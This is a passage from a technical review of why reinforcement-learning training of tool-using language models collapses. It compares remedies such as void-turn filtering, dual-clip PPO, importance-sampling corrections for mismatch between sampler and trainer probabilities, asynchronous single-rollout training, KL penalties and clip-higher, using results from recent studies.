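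Dual-clip PPO is an easy fix that caps the ratio for negative advantages. The training library verl sets the cap at 3 by default. *DCPO* (2025) uses 10 for both positive and negative advantages. Liu and Chen use 1.2 and also limit small ratios when the advantage is positive. In their text-only mathematics training, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 23.4 points higher in pass@64 on AIME 2024 than with ordinary GRPO, but only 5.6 points higher in avg@64. That fits their view that oversized corrections eliminate alternative ways of solving a problem.

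The default cap in verl also raises a doubt about the SimpleTIR explanation, because Xue and colleagues built their training code on that library. If the cap was active in their runs, ratios above 3 could not have contributed to a gradient, and something else must have caused the spikes.

### Blame for the early turns

Unlikely tokens also distort credit assignment. Suppose a model produces eight rollouts for the counting problem. Four answer in a single turn, and two of those are correct. The other four begin with a good program and get `333 199 66` back, but only one reaches the right answer, and three fail in a later turn. With three successes in eight, each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The advantages add up to +1.03 for the single-turn rollouts and −1.03 for the multi-turn ones. The update therefore favours answering in a single turn, even though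 all four programs were good.

Xue and colleagues argue that this drives models back to single-turn answers, because the unlikely tokens are concentrated in later turns. Deng and colleagues found a similar problem in search. They counted the first query of a failed rollout as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a successful rollout. By step 140, about 60% of the first queries in failed rollouts were correct by this test, yet training penalised them all.

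If good programs usually lead to a breakdown two turns later, they currently earn less reward than a direct answer, so the policy gradient correctly favors the direct answer. But the model then settles into avoiding tool use before it has learned to continue from the interpreter's output. Liu and Chen add that a single advantage shared across tokens gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate of what each token contributed, and that this noise does the most damage where the correction has no upper limit.

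### Void-turn filtering

SimpleTIR masks the loss for any rollout that contains a void turn, which is a turn with neither a complete code block nor a final answer. The model may have broken off in the middle of a program, repeated itself, or sampled the end-of-text token too soon. Because the masked rollout contributes no gradient, its unlikely tokens can't cause a gradient spike, and its sound early turns aren't penalized.

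Xue and colleagues give an example from AIME 2024, a geometry problem about chains of tangent circles. One turn of the model's attempt was void, meaning it contained neither a complete program nor an answer, and the text was corrupted in that turn and after it. They say that void turns are rare in successful rollouts, so a void turn works as a warning sign.

They tested the filter on Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without mathematical specialisation, and compared it with four alternatives:

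| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Void-turn filtering | 50.5 | 88.4 |
| No filtering | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Mask the least probable tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Mask the tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| Stop at a void turn but keep the rollout | 26.1 | 77.3 |

The scores are avg@32, and each is the run's highest within 1,000 steps. This favours the unstable runs because it ignores what happened after their peak. Even so, the smallest gap on AIME is 24 points, which is much too large for ordinary variation between runs to explain.

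The table supports the filter more strongly than the explanation for it. If unlikely tokens and large ratios cause the collapse, masking those tokens should prevent it, but doing so gained only 2.5 and 5.5 points on AIME. Xue and colleagues reply that the thresholds are hard to tune and that masking single tokens doesn't fix the credit problem. Their last comparison supports the second point, because stopping at the void turn prevents further garbage but still penalises the early turns, and the score stays at 26.1. However, the void turn's tokens stay in the loss, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of penalising the early turns from the effect of large gradients. Masking only the void turn, while still penalising the turns before it, would separate the two.

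### What the filter throws away

Leaving out failures biases the training data. Suppose that rollouts with a void turn always score 0, and ignore clipping and the division by $\sigma$. With a baseline $b$, these rollouts would normally contribute $-b\,\nabla P(\text{void})$ to the expected gradient, where $P(\text{void})$ is the probability that a rollout contains a void turn. Masking them removes this contribution, so the model trains on

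$$\nabla J + b\,\nabla P(\text{void})$$

instead of $\nabla J$. Void turns no longer cost the model anything directly. They become rarer only because training makes complete rollouts more likely, and the bias increases with $b$, which is roughly the model's success rate. SimpleTIR's scores suggest that the indirect pressure was enough in practice.

It also matters whether masked rollouts still count towards the group average. In the example with eight attempts, the total advantages are:

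| Treatment of the three broken rollouts | Single-turn rollouts | Multi-turn rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | +1.03 | −1.03 |
| Mask their loss but count their rewards | +1.03 | +1.29 |
| Remove them before averaging | −0.82 | +0.82 |

Removing the three rollouts before averaging reverses the original preference, because the one remaining multi-turn rollout is then compared with single-turn attempts that fail half the time. Counting their rewards in the average has a milder effect. *SynPlanResearch-R1* explicitly counts them, but it defines a void turn differently, covering rollouts that have no valid answer only because they hit the token or turn limit.

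A broader worry is that a model can't learn to recover from errors it never trains on. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of models that work in a command line, warns that selecting successful rollouts can remove the failed installations and repairs that would teach a model to diagnose problems. Void-turn filtering largely avoids this problem. It keeps rollouts in which a program crashes, because the code block is still complete, and rollouts that end in a wrong answer. Among correct solutions by the 32-billion-parameter SimpleTIR model, 38% included the correction of an earlier error, so void-turn filtering hadn't eliminated error correction. Some methods filter more strictly. *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, drops rollouts in which the tool execution failed.

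Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a void turn may not be a useful warning sign in other tasks. In a conversation, for instance, a model should sometimes ask the user for a missing detail, but a rule that requires a tool call or a final answer in every turn would discard that response. They also limited rollouts to ten turns, which may be too few for more complex agent tasks.

### A slow decline before the spike

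Deng and colleagues think training starts to fail well before the gradients explode. In their search training, the probability of correct rollouts at first stayed flat while the reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120, the probability declined slowly while the reward kept rising and the gradient norm remained steady. Then the probability dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the run collapsed.

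Deng and colleagues argue that training collapses because lowering the probability of failed rollouts also lowers that of correct ones, which share much of their text. The effect is strongest when the failed rollouts are already unlikely, since unlikely tokens have larger gradients. As correct rollouts become less likely too, each update does more harm than the last. To stop this, they added a penalty that applies when an update reduces the total probability of a turn in a rollout that scored average or above. Without the penalty, one model collapsed around step 200. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it. Four Qwen2.5 models collapsed within 300 steps under ordinary GRPO but trained stably with the penalty.

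They also object that SimpleTIR's account doesn't explain why PPO tends to be steadier than GRPO. This is a good objection to the part about importance ratios, because both algorithms clip in the same way. The credit problem explains the difference better, because PPO's critic can give a sound early turn a different advantage from the failure that follows. In the *RAGEN* experiments, however, PPO was steadier on only two games. GRPO was steadier on Frozen Lake, possibly because the slippery grid made it hard for PPO's critic to estimate how an attempt would turn out.

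Deng and colleagues' results are indirect evidence about code interpreters, since their only tool was search. But their account shares much with SimpleTIR's. In both, tool output makes the model's text less likely, training on failed rollouts makes good turns less likely, and negative advantages cause the damage. The practical difference is in what to monitor, because the probability of correct rollouts gave warning dozens of steps before the gradient norm did.

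### When the call format breaks

In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a different kind of collapse. They trained models to call functions on BFCL-V3, a benchmark of multi-turn tasks such as booking a flight and then posting about it. The model writes each call's function name and arguments between an opening and a closing marker. These markers and the one that ends a turn are control tokens. They have no meaning for the user, but the software uses them to separate calls from ordinary replies.

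Hao and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on 300 tasks for 300 steps. The reward was 1 only if both the final state of the simulated system and the calls themselves were correct. Under plain GRPO, the Qwen2.5 model at first kept calls and replies separate. Then stray markers began to appear in ordinary replies. By the end, the model typically produced an opening marker and immediately ended its turn.

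Hao and colleagues argue that the collapsed model could still use tools, but no longer in the call format it had trained on. They tested this by running it on another benchmark, ACEBench. With the training format, it scored 0, compared with 31.6 for the untrained model. With ACEBench's own format, it scored 24.75, compared with 26.0. The weights were the same in both tests, so the skill can't have disappeared. But neither model solved any multi-turn tasks in ACEBench's format, so the surviving skill is making simple calls, which the model could do before reinforcement learning began.

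They then tried several ways of adding supervision:

- **Fine-tuning first.** The model imitates correct solutions before reinforcement learning starts.
- **Correct solution in the group.** One of the eight rollouts for each task is the reference solution.
- **Hints.** Two of the eight rollouts get a hint in the prompt, which the trainer removes before computing the update.
- **Alternating with corrections.** Reinforcement learning alternates with fine-tuning on the reference solutions to tasks that the model failed on every attempt.
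- **Alternating with critiques.** This adds written analyses of the model's attempts, which another language model produces.

The scores below are averages in percent, and the ACEBench columns are for the Qwen2.5 model:

| Training | BFCL-V3, Qwen2.5 | BFCL-V3, Qwen3 | ACEBench, familiar format | ACEBench, new format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| GRPO only | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 24.75 |
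| Fine-tuning only | 16.75 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Correct solution in the group | 1.5 | 0 | 23.2 | 25.75 |
| Hints | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Alternating with corrections | 20.0 | 23.25 | 21.6 | 8.75 |
| Alternating with critiques | 25.75 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

Only the two alternating methods improved both models and kept them working to the end of reinforcement learning. Mixing supervision into the rollouts didn't help, probably because the trainer treated text as if the model had sampled it under the training prompt when it hadn't. These scores are from the final checkpoint, so a model that scored zero may have done better earlier in the run. Qwen3, for example, improved for a while after fine-tuning before it collapsed.

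Alternating lowered scores on ACEBench. Compared with no training at all, the critiques method lost about 6 points in the familiar format and 14 in the new one, while the corrections method lost 10 and 17. Fine-tuning repairs the markers by teaching one exact way of writing a call, and the model then struggles with any other. This may not matter for a system that uses only one format, but for a general assistant the harm outweighs the benefit.

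Qwen3's collapse after fine-tuning may have a more ordinary cause, inconsistent formatting. When the model's reasoning mode is off, its format includes an empty reasoning section before each answer. The fine-tuning data omitted that section but the reinforcement learning prompts included it, and Hao and colleagues think this inconsistency destabilised training.

### One failure or two?

The two accounts mostly describe different failures. In SimpleTIR's account, the broken text consists of tokens with very low probability under the model, and the gradients are huge. In the final state described by Hao and colleagues, the broken text has become the most likely output. The square-root factor for a token with probability 0.99 is about 0.01, and if every rollout in a group is an empty call, every reward and every advantage is 0. The gradient almost vanishes, which would explain why the model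 doesn't recover. The probabilities of the tokens in the broken turns can be used to tell which failure occurred in a run.

The set-ups differ in a way consistent with this. Xue and colleagues avoided chat templates because a base model hasn't learned their special tokens. Their models called the interpreter with ordinary code fences, so there were no tool-call markers to over-amplify. Hao and colleagues used instruction-tuned models with the standard markers, and these models were about a quarter of the size of SimpleTIR's smaller model.

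It's still unclear why reinforcement learning starts to amplify the markers, given that empty calls receive no reward. Hao and colleagues point to a lack of structural supervision, but this explains only why nothing stopped the amplification. Li's formulas suggest a possible cause. When training lowers the probability of a token in a failed rollout, the logits of the other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities. Near the start or end of a turn, the most likely alternatives will often be control tokens, so a long series of failures could keep raising their logits. If this is right, both collapses originate in penalties for failed rollouts, and a cap on negative updates might help with both.

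## When sampling and training probabilities disagree

One program usually samples the rollouts and another computes the gradients. Even with identical weights, the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, so the importance ratio can differ from 1 before training has changed the weights.

### Two gaps in one ratio

Sampling programs such as vLLM and training programs do the same arithmetic in different orders. Computers round after each addition, so the order affects the result, and the order can depend on how many requests share a batch. The differences are usually tiny, but *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) shows a sentence where the sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer, using the same weights, gave a higher probability to a colon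 and a line break.

Let $q(y_t)$ be the probability the sampler gave to a token, and let $\pi$ stand for probabilities that the trainer computes. The full ratio then has two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{q(y_t)} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)}}_{r_t} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)}{q(y_t)}}_{k_t}$$

$r_t$ measures how much training has changed the token's probability since it was sampled. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) calls the logarithm of $r_t$ the policy lag. $k_t$ compares the trainer's probability with the sampler's under the same weights, and training-inference mismatch here refers to this difference. Suppose the sampler gave a token probability 0.100, the trainer gives it 0.105 under the same weights, and a few updates raise that to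 0.126. Then $r_t = 1.2$, $k_t = 1.05$ and the full ratio is 1.26.

Making several updates from one batch moves $r_t$ away from 1 without changing $k_t$, whereas sampling in low-precision arithmetic to save time moves $k_t$ away from 1 without changing $r_t$. Ordinary clipping often does not account for $k_t$, because many trainers recompute the old probabilities and never use the sampler's.

### What makes both gaps wider

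Tool use widens both gaps. A multi-turn rollout has more tokens, so it has more chances to include a bad one. It also takes longer to finish, so the model may have changed by the time the trainer uses the rollout.

Unfamiliar tool output adds to this because it leads to unlikely tokens, as the previous section explained. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the mismatch depends on the trainer's probability $p_t = \pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)$:

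$$k_t - 1 = (1 - p_t)(e^{\varepsilon_t} - 1)$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the difference between the log-odds that the two programs give to the token. If $\varepsilon_t = 0.1$, the ratio is off by 0.1% for a token with probability 0.99, but by about 10% for a token with probability 0.01. In Yu and colleagues' measurements, the typical size of $\varepsilon_t$ hardly depended on the token's probability, so the ratios are least accurate for unlikely tokens. Policy lag has a similar effect, because a given change in the weights changes the log-probabilities of unlikely tokens more.

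In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Because the router either selects an expert or skips it, a rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, which changes the input to every later layer. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues found that $e^{\varepsilon_t}$ averaged about 7 while its square averaged 9.2 million, which means a few enormous outliers dominate. A weight update can also change the router's choice, so the policy lag can increase suddenly too.

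### How small errors compound

To correct a whole rollout exactly, the trainer would have to weight it by the product of its tokens' ratios. If every ratio were 1.01, the product over 2,000 tokens would be

$$1.01^{2000} = e^{2000 \ln 1.01} \approx e^{19.9} \approx 4 \times 10^8$$

and this one rollout would drown out the rest of the batch. That is the worst case, because every error points the same way. If each ratio were 1% too high or too low at random, the errors would mostly cancel, and the product would typically stay between 0.64 and 1.56.

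Real errors tend to go in one direction, because the expected value of the log-ratio $\log k_t$ on tokens that the sampler draws is minus a KL divergence, which is never positive. With a sampler that used 8-bit arithmetic, Li, Zhou and Lan found that the log-ratios of long responses added up to a gap of about 8.9, a factor of roughly 7,000, even though no response exceeded 377 tokens. After they applied a correction at each token, the error left in the update was no larger than ordinary gradient noise. A gap this large is mainly a danger to methods that multiply the token ratios together.

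Most corrections therefore treat each token separately. This keeps the weights from exploding, but it corrects only the probability of the next token and takes the preceding text as given. If the sampler produces text to which the trainer assigns almost no probability, the tokens that follow are not down-weighted for it.

### Collapse from mismatch alone

Zhong and colleagues tested whether mismatch alone can ruin training. They built a sampler, VeXact, whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit, and compared it with vLLM in text-only mathematics training. They made one update per batch, so there was no policy lag. With vLLM, Qwen3-30B-A3B improved until about step 280, then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With VeXact, the reward kept rising and reached 0.753. A dense 1.7-billion-parameter model (one without experts) was also much more stable with VeXact.

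They then trained the dense model with GRPO and four updates per batch. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and old probabilities recomputed by the trainer, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. Using vLLM's recorded probabilities instead avoided the final crash, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. Runs with two more random seeds supported the same conclusion.

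Recorded probabilities don't solve the problem, even though they give the correct ratio. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the gradient improving the trainer's version of the model while the sampler's version generates the next rollouts. The usual monitor, the estimated KL divergence from the old policy, was also little help. In the run with recomputed probabilities, it looked normal for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

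VeXact removes the cause of the mismatch, but its fixed order of arithmetic slows sampling. Most of the other remedies leave some mismatch and limit its effect.

### Truncating weights and rejecting rollouts

Truncated importance sampling multiplies each token's clipped term by $k_t$, up to a cap $C$:

$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{\sum_t m_{i,t}}\sum_t m_{i,t}\,\min(k_{i,t}, C)\,\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)$$

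The cap introduces some bias but prevents a few tokens from dominating the gradient. Yu and colleagues argue that a fixed cap is too strict for unlikely tokens and too loose for likely ones. Their calibrated version replaces $C$ with $1 + \lambda(1 - p_t)$. With their default of $\lambda = 2.3$, the cap is 3.07 for a token with probability 0.1 and 1.23 for one with probability 0.9.

Sequence-level rejection drops the whole rollout if its total mismatch is too large. One version keeps a rollout only if

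$$\sum_t m_{i,t}\,(k_{i,t} - 1 - \log k_{i,t}) \le \tau$$

Each term is zero when the two programs agree and positive otherwise, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. A 1% error adds 0.00005, whereas a token with $k_t = 0.025$ adds 2.7, over 50,000 times as much. Because the sum grows with length, a fixed threshold also rejects long rollouts more often. In tool-use training these may be the rollouts with the most interpreter calls, so the threshold needs to be chosen carefully.

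Zhong and colleagues found that training with both truncation and rejection closely tracked the VeXact run. Rejecting rollouts based on $k_t$ worked better than using the full ratio, which also includes the intended change in the policy. They tested this on text-only mathematics.

### One update per batch and the same experts

Fully on-policy training makes one update per batch, so the model computing the gradient has the same weights that sampled the rollouts. This makes $r_t = 1$ and leaves only $k_t$, but the trainer needs new rollouts for every update.

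Routing replay reduces $k_t$ in mixture-of-experts models. If $E_j$ is an expert and $g_j$ its weight, the output of a layer for input $h$ is

$$\sum_{j \in S} g_j(h)\,E_j(h)$$

where $S$ is the set of experts that the router picks. Normally the trainer picks its own set. With replay, the sampler records the set it used for every token, and the trainer uses that set again. Replay does nothing for dense models, and rounding differences within each expert remain.

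In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested both remedies in tool-use training as part of a method they call TRICE. The model solved olympiad-level problems with Python, and the reward depended only on the answer. When they split each batch into four parts and made four updates, training quickly collapsed. Making one update per batch stabilized training, and adding routing replay raised the final score and limited the mismatch. They argue that tool output already pushes the model into unfamiliar contexts, so training can tolerate little additional drift. The supervised checkpoint also matters, since an overtrained one had about five times the mismatch.

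This is the most direct evidence on tool use, but it doesn't show that several updates per batch always fail. SimpleTIR also made four updates per batch, and its dense 7-billion-parameter model trained stably once void turns were filtered out. Cheng and colleagues' model used expert routing and had much longer rollouts, with up to 65,536 tokens and 128 tool calls. Their settings also include truncated importance sampling. If the four-update run used it too, it didn't keep that run stable. The stable run wasn't perfectly on-policy either, because the settings allow an unfinished rollout to continue in a later batch, after the weights have changed.

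### Why studies disagree about corrections

The strongest objection to importance-sampling corrections comes from *LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026). When the team trained a model to answer questions about images, entropy and the mismatch between sampling and training probabilities rose together until the model produced garbled text. Truncated importance sampling and a related correction delayed this by only a few steps. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also reports that such corrections sometimes only delay instability, and proposes a learning-rate schedule instead.

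The LongCat team traced the failures to a few tokens, sometimes just one in a rollout. Such a token might have a probability above 0.4 under the sampler but only 0.01 under the trainer, so $k_t$ is at most 0.025. Truncation can't help much here because it only caps large ratios. The small ratio nearly removes the bad token's own gradient, but the text after it keeps its normal weight. Corrections that average over a rollout can also miss the token, since a single ratio of 0.025 spread over 2,000 tokens gives a geometric mean of 0.998. The team instead filtered the data by the absolute difference between the two probabilities at each token, which it says kept the noise out of training.

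This partly reconciles LongCat's result with the success of Zhong and colleagues, who summed the mismatch over the rollout instead of averaging it, and a sum can reveal a single extreme token.

Yu and colleagues offer a different kind of positive evidence. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on text-only grade-school problems, with three seeds each, and averaged the accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

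| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Truncated, fixed cap | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Sequence-level rejection | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
| Calibrated cap | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The calibrated cap scored highest on all three models, but the uncorrected models also finished above their starting scores of 28.9, 35.2 and 67.8. The experiment therefore shows that the cap improved accuracy in runs that were already working, but provides little evidence about whether it can prevent collapse. A badly tuned correction can also be worse than none. Lowering the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 cut the first model's average to 8.9.

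Another reason for the disagreement is that the best correction depends on which gap is larger. Li, Zhou and Lan trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a text-only puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. One sampler used 8-bit arithmetic, and another kept its initial weights throughout the 40 training steps. They compared truncated importance sampling with score centering, which subtracts from each token's gradient $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ its average under the sampler:

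| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

On-policy training scored 46.5%. Centering fully repaired the damage from low precision, but no correction fully repaired the damage from stale weights. Li, Zhou and Lan explain that the numerical error stays about the same size throughout training, while the policy lag grows because each biased update moves the trainer further from the sampler, which makes the next update more biased.

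One proposed rule is to copy the new weights to the sampler when the effective sample size, $1/\mathbb{E}_q[r_t^2]$, falls below one half. This happens, for example, when a tenth of the tokens have a ratio slightly above 4 and the rest have ratios around two-thirds. The average ratio is still about 1, but a few tokens account for much of the total importance weight. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a stale sampler, truncated importance sampling alone ended at 0.5% accuracy. A method that combined clipping, centering and this rule reached 51.9%, compared with 57.6% for on-policy training, and needed to copy the weights only once per run.

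LongCat's failure may involve a similar loop. By Yu and colleagues' formula, mismatch grows as the model becomes less certain. If noisy updates make the model even less certain, a correction that removes only part of the noise would only delay the collapse. Nobody has tested this explanation in tool-use training, where uncertain text is especially common.

### When slow tools make rollouts stale

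Staleness is hard to avoid when rollouts call tools, because some finish quickly while others wait for dozens of programs to run. In synchronous training, the processors sit idle until the slowest rollout in the batch finishes. Asynchronous training updates the model as rollouts arrive, so a long rollout may contain text from several versions of the model. GRPO adds to the delay because a rollout's advantage can't be computed until the rest of its group finishes.

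In July 2026, Hou, Li and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, SAO, samples one rollout per problem and uses it as soon as it finishes. A critic supplies the baseline that a group of rollouts would have provided. They update the critic twice for every model update so that its estimates keep up with the model, and they freeze its attention layers because training them produced large gradients. When SAO computes advantages, it skips the interpreter's tokens and links the end of one turn directly to the start of the next.

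The trainer doesn't try to work out which version of the model wrote each token. It divides the current probability by the one the sampler recorded, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t)/q(y_t)$, so the ratio covers policy lag and numerical mismatch together. The weight on each token's gradient is then

$$f(\rho_t) = \begin{cases}\rho_t & \text{if } 1-\epsilon_\ell < \rho_t < 1+\epsilon_h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

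For mathematics, the limits are 0.7 and 6. Unlike PPO's clipping, this mask applies regardless of the sign of the advantage, so it also removes the oversized corrections described in the previous section.

Hou and colleagues tested SAO on competition mathematics with Python. They started from a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that they had fine-tuned on tool-use solutions:

| Training | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
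|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 80.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO, last score before collapse | 84.2 | 54.8 |
| GRPO with the mask | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| Single rollouts, running-average baseline | 79.8 | 55.3 |

Ordinary GRPO collapsed at about step 160, while SAO trained stably for around 1,000 steps. The mask brought most of the improvement, largely because it let training continue. Single rollouts added about four points, but only with a good critic. Using a running average of each problem's recent rewards instead did much worse. Fresher data may not account for all four points, because SAO also learned from a wider mix of problems in each update. Its batches of 128 rollouts covered 128 problems, while GRPO's batches of the same size covered 16.

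SAO has since been used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. Hou and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to smaller models or shorter rollouts. Asynchronous training also hasn't shown better accuracy than on-policy training, so the main reason to accept stale rollouts is to keep the hardware busy. Cheng and colleagues started from the same Qwen model and scored higher on both benchmarks, with 82.5% on BeyondAIME, though they used different training problems and evaluation limits.

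## General exploration settings and the tool-call budget

Even in a stable training run, the model can settle on one way of using the interpreter. To avoid this, it has to explore by trying different solution methods, writing different programs, and varying when and how often it calls the interpreter. Trainers can encourage exploration by loosening settings that apply to every token or by changing how many calls a rollout may contain.

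### New methods or new wording

In the counting problem, a model could combine the counts of multiples of 3, 5 and 15, test every number below 1000 in a loop, or work by hand and use the interpreter only as a check. One method may succeed where another fails, which gives GRPO a useful comparison. Starting a solution with "First" instead of "To begin" is random variation in wording and doesn't change the method.

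Policy entropy doesn't distinguish variation in wording from variation in strategy. Suppose a rollout has one strategic decision, whether to write a program, and twenty places where either of two wordings would work. If a model always writes the program but chooses evenly between the wordings, the entropies at these positions add up to $20 \times 0.69 \approx 13.9$ nats. If it fixes the wording and writes the program half the time, they add up to 0.69 nats. Higher entropy is therefore weak evidence of exploration. A higher pass@k is somewhat better evidence, because at least some of the variety has to lead to correct answers.

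### Removing the KL penalty

The KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, which is a problem if the starting model hardly ever calls the interpreter. The effect is easiest to calculate for a single choice between calling and not calling. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(\text{call})}{\pi(\text{no call})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{call})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{no call})}\; e^{\Delta R/\beta}$$

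where $\Delta R$ is how much a call raises the expected reward. Suppose the starting model makes the call 1% of the time, and calling raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds grow by a factor of $e^3 \approx 20$, so even a perfectly trained model would call only 17% of the time. With $\beta = 0.001$, the factor is $e^{300}$ and the penalty has practically no effect. (GRPO's division by $\sigma$ changes the scale of the rewards, but $\beta$ matters in the same way.)

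*DAPO* (2025), a text-only training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a milder reason for dropping the penalty. The penalty came from training on human preferences, which aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point. A model learning long reasoning moves far anyway, so the restriction isn't needed. Xue and colleagues also set the penalty's coefficient to zero for SimpleTIR. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same in its tool-using mathematics runs, though it uses a coefficient of 0.1 in a text-only experiment.

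However, a KL penalty can also preserve variety. If the starting model makes the call half the time, the same formula with $\beta = 0.1$ gives 95%, so about one attempt in twenty still doesn't use the interpreter. Without a penalty, training can push that share to zero. ProRL, a text-only project with unusually long training, kept the penalty partly to stabilise entropy. A penalty therefore makes more sense for a model that already uses the interpreter in several ways than for a base model that rarely uses it.

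There is little direct evidence from tool use. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a code interpreter. They attributed their GRPO baseline's poor exploration to "strong KL-regularization" and tight clipping. But they report a KL coefficient of 0.001 for the baseline, which is not strong by the calculation above, and they didn't test removing the penalty alone.

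### Tracing a token through clip-higher

Clip-higher raises only the upper limit on the importance ratio. Suppose a model nearly always reasons in text, and the token that opens a Python block has a probability of 0.01. One rollout samples it and reaches the correct answer. The trainer makes four updates from this batch, and each raises the token's probability by a tenth unless clipping removes the gradient:

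| Before update | Upper limit 1.2 | Upper limit 1.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100, ratio 1.00: gradient | 0.0100, ratio 1.00: gradient |
| 2 | 0.0110, ratio 1.10: gradient | 0.0110, ratio 1.10: gradient |
| 3 | 0.0121, ratio 1.21: no gradient | 0.0121, ratio 1.21: gradient |
| 4 | 0.0121, ratio 1.21: no gradient | 0.0133, ratio 1.33: no gradient |

The difference is tiny after one batch, but it compounds because the ratio resets to 1 with each new batch. After ten such batches, the probability would be 0.067 with the symmetric clip and 0.174 with the asymmetric one.

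The example also shows two limitations of clip-higher. The model has to sample the token before training can reinforce it, and a choice with probability 0.01 appears in only 8% of groups of eight rollouts. Clip-higher also needs several updates per batch to have an effect. *DAPO* made 16. With a single update, the ratio is still 1 when the trainer computes the gradient, so neither clipping bound applies. Cheng and colleagues' remedy for collapse is to make one update per batch, which makes clip-higher almost irrelevant.

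Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why clipping affects entropy at all. They consider random rewards, so that the reward has no systematic effect of its own. To a first approximation, the change in entropy at a given position is then proportional to

$$p\,\big(\mathbb{E}[-\log \pi \mid \text{below lower limit}] - H\big) - q\,\big(\mathbb{E}[-\log \pi \mid \text{above upper limit}] - H\big)$$

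where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that a token's ratio lies below the lower limit or above the upper one. The average of $-\log\pi$ over all tokens is the entropy $H$, so each bracket is positive if the clipped tokens are less likely than usual. Park and colleagues argue that this is typical of pretrained language models, which put most of their probability on a few tokens. The upper limit then lowers entropy by blocking increases for rare tokens, while the lower limit raises it by blocking further decreases.

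This suggests that tightening the lower limit can also preserve variety. In text-only tests, *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that entropy rose throughout training with a lower limit of 0.9, but fell quickly towards zero with a limit of 0.8 or less. Accuracy suffered at both extremes. If the model is too random, few rollouts succeed, and GRPO has little to learn from.

### Does clip-higher improve accuracy?

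*DAPO* added its techniques one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter model and measured avg@32 on AIME 2024:

| Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + leave truncated rollouts out of the loss | 36 |
| + clip-higher | 38 |
| + penalise overlong rollouts gradually | 41 |
| + weight all tokens equally | 42 |
| + replace groups with all-equal outcomes | 50 |

Clip-higher accounts for two of the twenty points. That figure may depend on the order in which the techniques were added, but the other changes clearly matter more in this sequence. Clip-higher can have a larger effect elsewhere. *Learning on the Job* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on programming-contest problems and reports that entropy kept falling and test accuracy was poor with symmetric clipping, while a higher upper limit greatly improved accuracy.

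Yu, Yang and colleagues compared two recipes for training a 4-billion-parameter model with a code interpreter, after fine-tuning it on tool-use solutions. Plain GRPO reached at best 54.7% on AIME 2024 and 40.9% on AIME 2025, while the recipe with clip-higher reached 70.9% and 68.1%. These gains of 16 and 27 points can't be credited to clip-higher alone, because the second recipe also penalised overlong rollouts. In *DAPO*, two changes to the handling of long rollouts added nine points, compared with two from clip-higher.

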